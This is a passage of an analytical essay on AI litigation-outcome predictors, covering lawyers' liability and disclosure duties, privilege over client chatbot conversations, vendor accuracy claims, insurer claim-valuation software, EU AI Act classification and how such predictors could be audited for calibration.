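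Negligence liability doesn't closely match the cost of miscalibration. The earlier claimant refuses $50,000 because of an 80% forecast when her true chance is 65%. Refusing the offer leaves her $70,000 worse off if she loses, counting her costs, and $30,000 better off if she wins, in which case she has nothing to sue over. The bad forecast costs her $5,000 on average, but full compensation in every losing case would average $24,500 (35% of $70,000). Not every client would sue or be able to prove negligence, so actual liability is probably far smaller.

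A forecast that was too low carries less risk for the lawyer than one that was too high, because a client who settled for too little has to prove what she would otherwise have received, without a judgment to point to. English courts can award damages for a lost chance. If a lawyer's negligence deprives a client of a claim, the court may have to estimate how likely that claim was to succeed.

Because California gives mediation communications unusually strong protection, lawyers there have been able to keep settlement advice given in mediation out of later negligence suits. A client there has good reason to ask for the forecast and its track record in writing before mediation begins.

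Lawyers might one day face complaints for failing to consult a predictor. The Alabama State Bar expects AI to become part of basic competence. A general duty to use predictors would be premature, because the evidence doesn't show that predictors are better calibrated than lawyers on undecided cases.

### Opponents, mediators and courts

A lawyer generally has no duty to disclose a forecast to the other side. She can keep a 30% forecast to herself, just as she would her own doubts. Under Model Rule 4.1, however, she may not make a false statement of material fact, and a half-truth can amount to one.

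The rule leaves room for bluffing such as "We expect to win," which negotiators discount as opinion. But "An independent system tested on 5,000 cases gives us 80%" includes factual claims that can be false. A lawyer who ran the tool ten times and quoted only the highest answer is at serious risk of misleading the other side, even though the tool did give 80% once.

The case is harder when a defence lawyer's client has its own settlement files. In the earlier example of selection effects, a predictor trained on public judgments gave claimants a 39% chance of winning, but settlement records pointed to about 60%. The lawyer may keep the client's records private and argue that the claim is weak. But if she presents the 39% as reliable, knowing it is too low, she comes close to telling a half-truth, particularly when the claimant has no lawyer to question it.

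The limits on delegation may become stricter. A proposed Florida Bar opinion would bar lawyers from letting AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, negotiate claims. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reported on December 3 that a committee was due to vote on the proposal the following week, and that a final vote would probably come in the spring.

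Mediators, who help the parties reach agreement without deciding the case, must be truthful with both sides. Waldman (2026), in *Lawyer-Mediators and ABA Opinion 518*, credits an October 2025 ABA opinion with clarifying this obligation for lawyers who act as mediators. Showing each party only a forecast of its own defeat, as the Mexican court's mediators proposed, seems hard to reconcile with this obligation unless both parties know about the arrangement.

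Consent can make an AI figure less troubling. In an example from the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, a landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor of a lease, who would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a number and got $275,000. Without revealing it, he asked both sides whether they would accept the figure if talks failed, and they agreed. They then settled at $270,000 on their own. The parties chose the procedure, but they agreed to be bound by a number without knowing how ChatGPT had arrived at it. The number was exactly half of the landlord's demand, and if ChatGPT simply halved the demand, the landlord could have obtained a higher figure by demanding more.

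Courts rarely see forecasts, so most of their AI rules concern fabricated citations. Since June 2026, a lawyer who signs a court paper in New York certifies that it contains no fabricated material. Legal AI Governance (2026), a website that tracks such rules, notes that the rule doesn't require lawyers to disclose AI use, although many individual judges require it.

A federal judge must weigh the risks of going to trial before approving a class-action settlement, so a lawyer could cite a low win probability to justify a modest one. Both sides want the settlement approved at that point, so neither has a reason to challenge the figure. The duty of candour forbids the lawyer to mislead the judge, and the judge has good reason to ask for the same track record of the forecasting system that a client would need.

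### When the other side can read the client's chats

Opponents may also obtain a forecast that nobody meant to show them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York, Jed Rakoff, held that neither protected a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

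In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. Bradley Heppner, who faced fraud charges, used Claude after learning that he was a target of the investigation. Without his lawyers' direction, he wrote reports on possible defences, which he later shared with them. Federal agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Rakoff gave three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties. Third, Heppner had not gone to Claude to obtain legal advice from it, though Rakoff thought this point was closer. Sharing the documents with his lawyers afterwards didn't make them privileged.

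Rakoff added that any privileged information Heppner had typed into Claude lost its protection. A client who pastes in her lawyer's estimate of 60% and asks whether it sounds right may therefore expose the lawyer's advice as well as her own question. If a chatbot's low forecast persuades a claimant to accept anything above $20,000, a defendant who reads the chat can offer slightly more than that. Asking a chatbot to list the weaknesses in one's case, an exercise that brought students' estimates closer together, could also give the other side that list.

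The ruling is narrower than it may sound. *Using AI without waiving privilege* (2026), a note from the law firm McDermott, describes it as settled doctrine applied to new facts. Rakoff left open whether privilege might cover a client who used Claude because her lawyer told her to, since the tool might then resemble an expert assisting the lawyer. Business versions with stricter confidentiality terms might resolve his concern about the privacy policy, but the chatbot still wouldn't be a lawyer.

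Civil litigants may have a better argument for work-product protection. Rakoff limited the doctrine to material that lawyers prepare or request. He rejected *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision from his own district that had protected a claimant's own preparations. The federal civil rules expressly cover documents that a party prepares for litigation, so other judges may side with *Shih*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected AI-assisted work product. Until higher courts resolve the disagreement, a client can't safely assume that a chat with an AI about her chances will stay private.

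The proposed Florida opinion would have lawyers warn clients that their prompts, files and chat histories may not be privileged. Clients increasingly consult AI before they hire a lawyer (Robert, 2026, *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*), so the warning may come too late for many of them. Lawyers should therefore ask new clients at the first meeting which chatbots they have used, what information they shared and what forecasts they received.

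## How vendors, insurers and public authorities are held to account

A client who loses after being given a 70% chance of winning can't show from her own case that the forecast was wrong. Suppose claimants with that forecast win either 70% of the time, as they should, or 60%. A loss has a 30% chance in the first situation and a 40% chance in the second. If she thought both equally likely before the judgment, she should now think there is a 57% chance that the predictor is too optimistic, up only slightly from 50%.

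Strong evidence of miscalibration requires many forecasts. To detect a ten-point error in 70% forecasts four times out of five, while wrongly flagging an accurate predictor no more than one time in twenty, an investigator needs about 140 decided cases with that forecast. Detecting a five-point error takes about 530. A law firm may have a few hundred cases spread over the whole range of forecasts. Vendors and insurers have thousands, so holding them to account means getting them to keep a record of forecasts and outcomes and let someone else examine it.

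### Vendors' accuracy claims

Pre/Dicta sells forecasts of judges' rulings to litigators and in-house lawyers. Its listing on the Dallas Bar Association's website advertises 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss, which are defendants' early requests to end a case. The listing doesn't mention how many motions the company tested, when judges decided them or how often judges granted them. *Predictive Justice*, a law school blog post by Hendrix, repeats the 85% figure and adds that the database holds 13 million motions and 36 million docket entries from 20 years of federal cases. The amount of data the system could learn from is a poor guide to its accuracy on new motions. Neither Pre/Dicta nor Hendrix names an outside tester.

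An 85% score could be excellent or ordinary, depending on the base rate. If judges granted 80% of the motions in the test, the system would score only five points higher than always answering "granted". The score also depends on how the company counted motions that the judge granted in part. Leakage is possible too, since the system uses the track records of judges and law firms, which could include rulings made after the motion in question.

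Even a sound 85% accuracy rate wouldn't tell a lawyer whether to file a motion. Suppose a motion costs $20,000 and would save the defendant $100,000 if granted, so it is worth filing when the chance of success is above 20%. The system labels 100 possible motions "denied", and 85 of those labels are correct. The 100 might include 75 motions with a 5% chance and 25 with a 45% chance, for an average of 15 grants. A firm that trusts the label files none of them and gives up an average of $25,000 on each of the 25 stronger motions. To decide which motions to file, the firm needs the probability for each one and evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

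Motions suit an independent test because judges rule on them long before most contested cases end. A firm with a subscription could collect forecasts for 400 pending motions and compare them with the rulings. If the system got 340 right, its long-run accuracy would very probably be within about 3.5 percentage points of 85%.

### Claims without a test

In the United States, consumer-protection law offers one way to challenge a vendor that has not tested its product. DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, charged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

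In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to approve the final order against DoNotPay (FTC, 2025). The order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars DoNotPay from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

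The complaint concerned legal documents and advice, and the order binds only DoNotPay, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to forecasts. A vendor that advertises a percentage implies that it ran a test, and a regulator could ask to see that test.

Action against false advertising would leave much of the problem unsolved. A vendor could have good evidence for its accuracy figure and still give badly calibrated probabilities. The developer of a general chatbot may advertise nothing about lawsuits, and so have no claim to substantiate, even if the chatbot gives a win probability to anyone who asks.

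### Allstate and Colossus

Insurance regulators can demand records that customers never see. In 2009 they began examining how Allstate used Colossus, a program that recommends values for injury claims. According to CLM, a trade association for claims professionals, Allstate had paid fines for refusing to hand over records, and New York's Steven Nachman described a "cottage industry" of lawsuits and accusations over the software.

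Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led the examination. The resulting agreement is attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). Examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on over a million pages of documents and on data from nearly two million injury claims.

Colossus estimates a dollar range for harms such as pain, but not who would win. An adjuster enters medical details, and about 10,000 rules turn them into points for the severity of the injury. A curve converts the points into the dollar range. The adjuster also enters medical bills, lost wages and the claimant's share of any blame. Allstate periodically "tuned" the curve to recent settlements in each of 119 regions.

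The regulators did not find institutional underpayment, but they wanted closer management of how Allstate chose claims for tuning. In PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate's Use of Colossus Cleared* (2010), Nachman said that the program had been a "black box to regulators". He also told CLM that regional managers had too much discretion and that some left out important data, such as jury verdicts. The agreement, however, records no evidence of impropriety in any particular selection or tuning.

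The finding on underpayment is weaker than it sounds because the regulators made no finding about any particular payment. They had planned to review individual claim files if necessary, but decided it wasn't. The examination therefore couldn't determine how much of the 20% reduction McKinsey had found came from cutting waste and how much from underpaying claims.

Allstate agreed to pay $10 million to 45 states, according to Insurance Journal (2010). The money was for training examiners and covering the lead states' expenses, and none went to claimants. Allstate also agreed not to reward adjusters for settling above or below the program's figure, and to accept yearly compliance reviews until the end of 2015.

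The most interesting part is the tuning rule. For each region, Allstate had to calculate

payment rate = total paid / total recommended

and aim for a rate near 1.00, with no more than half of the claims paying more than Colossus recommended. A rate below 0.98 or above 1.02 would generally lead to a change in the curve.

Comparing Colossus's recommendations with Allstate's own payments resembles a calibration test, but a calibration test would use court awards. Suppose similar claims are worth $20,000 each in court and Colossus recommends $16,000. If adjusters negotiate around $16,000 and claimants accept, the payment rate is 1.00 and the curve does not change. This is plausible because Allstate settled over 90% of its Colossus claims within a range that its own staff had set after considering the program's figure.

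The rule can also hide differences between groups. If Colossus recommends the same amount for 200 claimants, and the 100 with lawyers get 20% more than that while the 100 without lawyers get 20% less, the payment rate is 1.00 and half the claims are paid above the recommendation.

Allstate leaves payments at or above the policy limit out of the calculation. These probably include some of its largest payments, but it also leaves out zero payments and those that don't exceed the claimant's bills and other direct losses. Staff then check any payment at least 50% above or below Colossus's figure and may remove it if something the program ignores had a large influence on the amount. They could remove a big jury verdict this way.

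Even so, the agreement set a numerical target, a schedule of 12 to 18 months, and a second check on at least 10% of the excluded claims. That is more than any rule described here requires of a litigation predictor. The agreement's main weakness is secrecy, because the regulators agreed to keep the examination materials confidential and Allstate's internal audit reports go to its own executives.

Claimants get a notice that Allstate may use Colossus and that the program's recommendation is one factor among many, but the notice doesn't include the recommendation. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, advises claimants to ask for the program's high and low figures, according to CLM.

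### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, including requirements on accuracy and human oversight. These uses include helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case, as well as similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration (European Union, 2024).

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes tools intended for the parties to a case and their lawyers from the high-risk category, because the parties don't act on a court's behalf. The claim Hendrix repeats, that the EU treats predictive justice systems as high-risk, is therefore too broad. The table applies the draft to some likely users of a predictor.

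| Intended user and task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, for suggestions based on similar past cases | Yes | The system helps with the decision itself |
| Expert whom the court appoints, to analyse a case for the judge | Probably | The expert acts on the court's behalf |
| Arbitrator, to apply the law to the facts | Yes | The award binds the parties |
| Mediator, to help the parties agree | Usually not | The parties can refuse |
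| Law firm or litigant, to forecast the case | No | They act for themselves |
| Car insurer, to value an injury claim | No | The insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

The Commission's exclusion of insurers from the category extends beyond car insurance to software for handling health insurance claims, even though this software may determine how much the insurer pays.

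Under the draft, only the judge's software is high-risk, and the parties' tools are left out. That is reasonable for cases a judge decides, because a lawyer's forecast binds nobody and a judge who never sees it can still decide correctly. But most disputes end without a judgment, and a forecast can then influence the result with no judge to correct it. A claimant who accepts $20,000 because of a predictor's mistake is no better protected than one who loses because of a judge's mistake.

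A system's classification depends on the purpose for which the provider supplies it. A vendor can't avoid the rules by requiring a judge to approve each suggestion, since the Commission writes that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A vendor that sells only to law firms probably can avoid them. A general chatbot is hard to classify when a judge asks it who should win, because the developer may never have intended that use.

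Consumers have a separate protection when they take a dispute to an out-of-court body. Under 2025 amendments to the EU directive on such bodies, the parties must be told when automated means are used in the decision, and they can ask for a human to review the outcome. These rules apply even to software that the AI Act doesn't cover.

None of the high-risk duties for courts apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date for this group of systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The classification could also change. The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification for comment in May 2026, and they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court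 of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, according to the companion volume on general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

### Courts' control over the data

Courts can influence predictors without regulating anyone, because developers depend on court records. Stiglitz argues that courts should use this power deliberately, since accurate forecasts have drawbacks as well as benefits. Like Alexander, he fears that weak-looking claims will stop reaching the judges who could change the law. His example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools. A predictor trained on earlier rulings would probably have forecast a loss for the plaintiffs. He also cites Chief Justice John Roberts, who worried that judges would need courage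 to rule against a confident forecast.

His mildest proposal is for courts to adjust when they announce which judges will hear an appeal. Most federal appeals go to a panel of judges, and knowing who they are helps predict the outcome. The appeals court for the District of Columbia names the panel about two months before the hearing, and the Eighth Circuit about one month before. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of the hearing. A court could announce its panels later to make forecasts less precise during settlement talks, or earlier to encourage more settlements.

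Stiglitz's other options are more far-reaching. Unsigned opinions would give developers less information about each judge, and a rule against publishing dissents, like the one at the EU's Court of Justice, would hide individual votes. He concedes that unsigned opinions might change the decisions and that suppressing dissents would be a dramatic step in the United States.

A predictor can still be calibrated without judges' names if it gives the average rate across judges, although the litigant learns less from that average. But developers would have to retrain any predictor that learned from the names, because it would no longer have them when it made forecasts.

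The strongest reason to keep judges' names public is that it lets outsiders examine the judges. Chen argues that forecasting models can expose influences that should not affect a ruling. He found that judges on US appeals courts were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to dissent in the quarter before a presidential election; the average dissent rate was 8%. He also suggests that a judge whose decisions are predictable before anyone knows the facts may be making snap judgments.

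Secrecy would probably hurt people without lawyers most, since firms that often appear before the same judges know those judges' habits anyway. It would also prevent an auditor from checking a predictor's results judge by judge. Announcing panels later avoids most of these problems, because the full record still becomes public afterwards.

### What an audit would require

An audit has to compare forecasts with outcomes, but neither the DoNotPay order nor the Colossus agreement requires that comparison. The operator of the predictor would log every forecast before the court decides, along with the date, the software version, the exact question and the documents the predictor used. An outsider should hold the log, because the operator could otherwise delete wrong forecasts. Reporting only the best of several tests can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. If a vendor tests ten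 versions, each on a separate set of 100 motions, and each version is right 80% of the time in the long run, the best score will be about 86% on average.

Many logged cases will settle, so the operator should also record the sums paid. Settled cases can differ systematically from those that reach judgment, so the auditor could ask experts to assess a random sample of the settled files.

Results by group need far more data. With five bands of forecasts and four kinds of claimant there are 20 combinations, and at 140 decided cases each the auditor needs 2,800. Testing so many combinations also produces false alarms. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of failing by luck, a perfectly calibrated predictor has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Retesting the failures on new cases removes most false alarms, since the chance that at least one combination fails both tests by luck is only about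 5%. A small vendor may never collect enough cases, and it should then tell buyers which groups it has too little data to check.

The auditor should also repeat the test after any important change in the law or the software, and score the later cases separately, because pooling them with older ones would hide drift. If 900 forecasts from before a new statute are accurate and 100 later ones are 20 points too high, the average error is only two points. It may take years for enough of the later cases to end. Until then, the operator should warn users that the forecasts are untested under the new law. Rulings on motions may give an earlier sign of trouble.

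Human review is the usual safeguard when a predictor declines a case, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. In Saka's Strasbourg test, a reviewer who saw only the cases that Claude Opus 4.8 declined would have missed all of its roughly 14 wrong decisions. Operators could also send reviewers a random tenth of the confident forecasts, although with so few cases that would catch only one or two of the errors.

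Reviewers may also do no better than the software on the cases it declines, because those cases are selected for being hard. Law PhD students did worse than simple models on employment tribunal claims when both were given the same short summaries. A reviewer adds most when she can get information the software lacked, for instance by questioning a witness. The test suggested earlier for lawyers, in which they record a probability before and after seeing the software's, would also show whether review helps. If reviewers do no better than the base rate, review adds cost without improving the forecasts.

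A right to request review works only if someone notices a problem. People who settle for too little rarely notice, so an auditor should review cases chosen at random instead of waiting for complaints.

Operators could publish results without disclosing individual case files. For each band of forecasts and each group of claimants, they could report the number of forecasts, the number of wins, and the number of cases that settled or received no forecast. Insurers could publish separate payment rates for claimants with and without lawyers.
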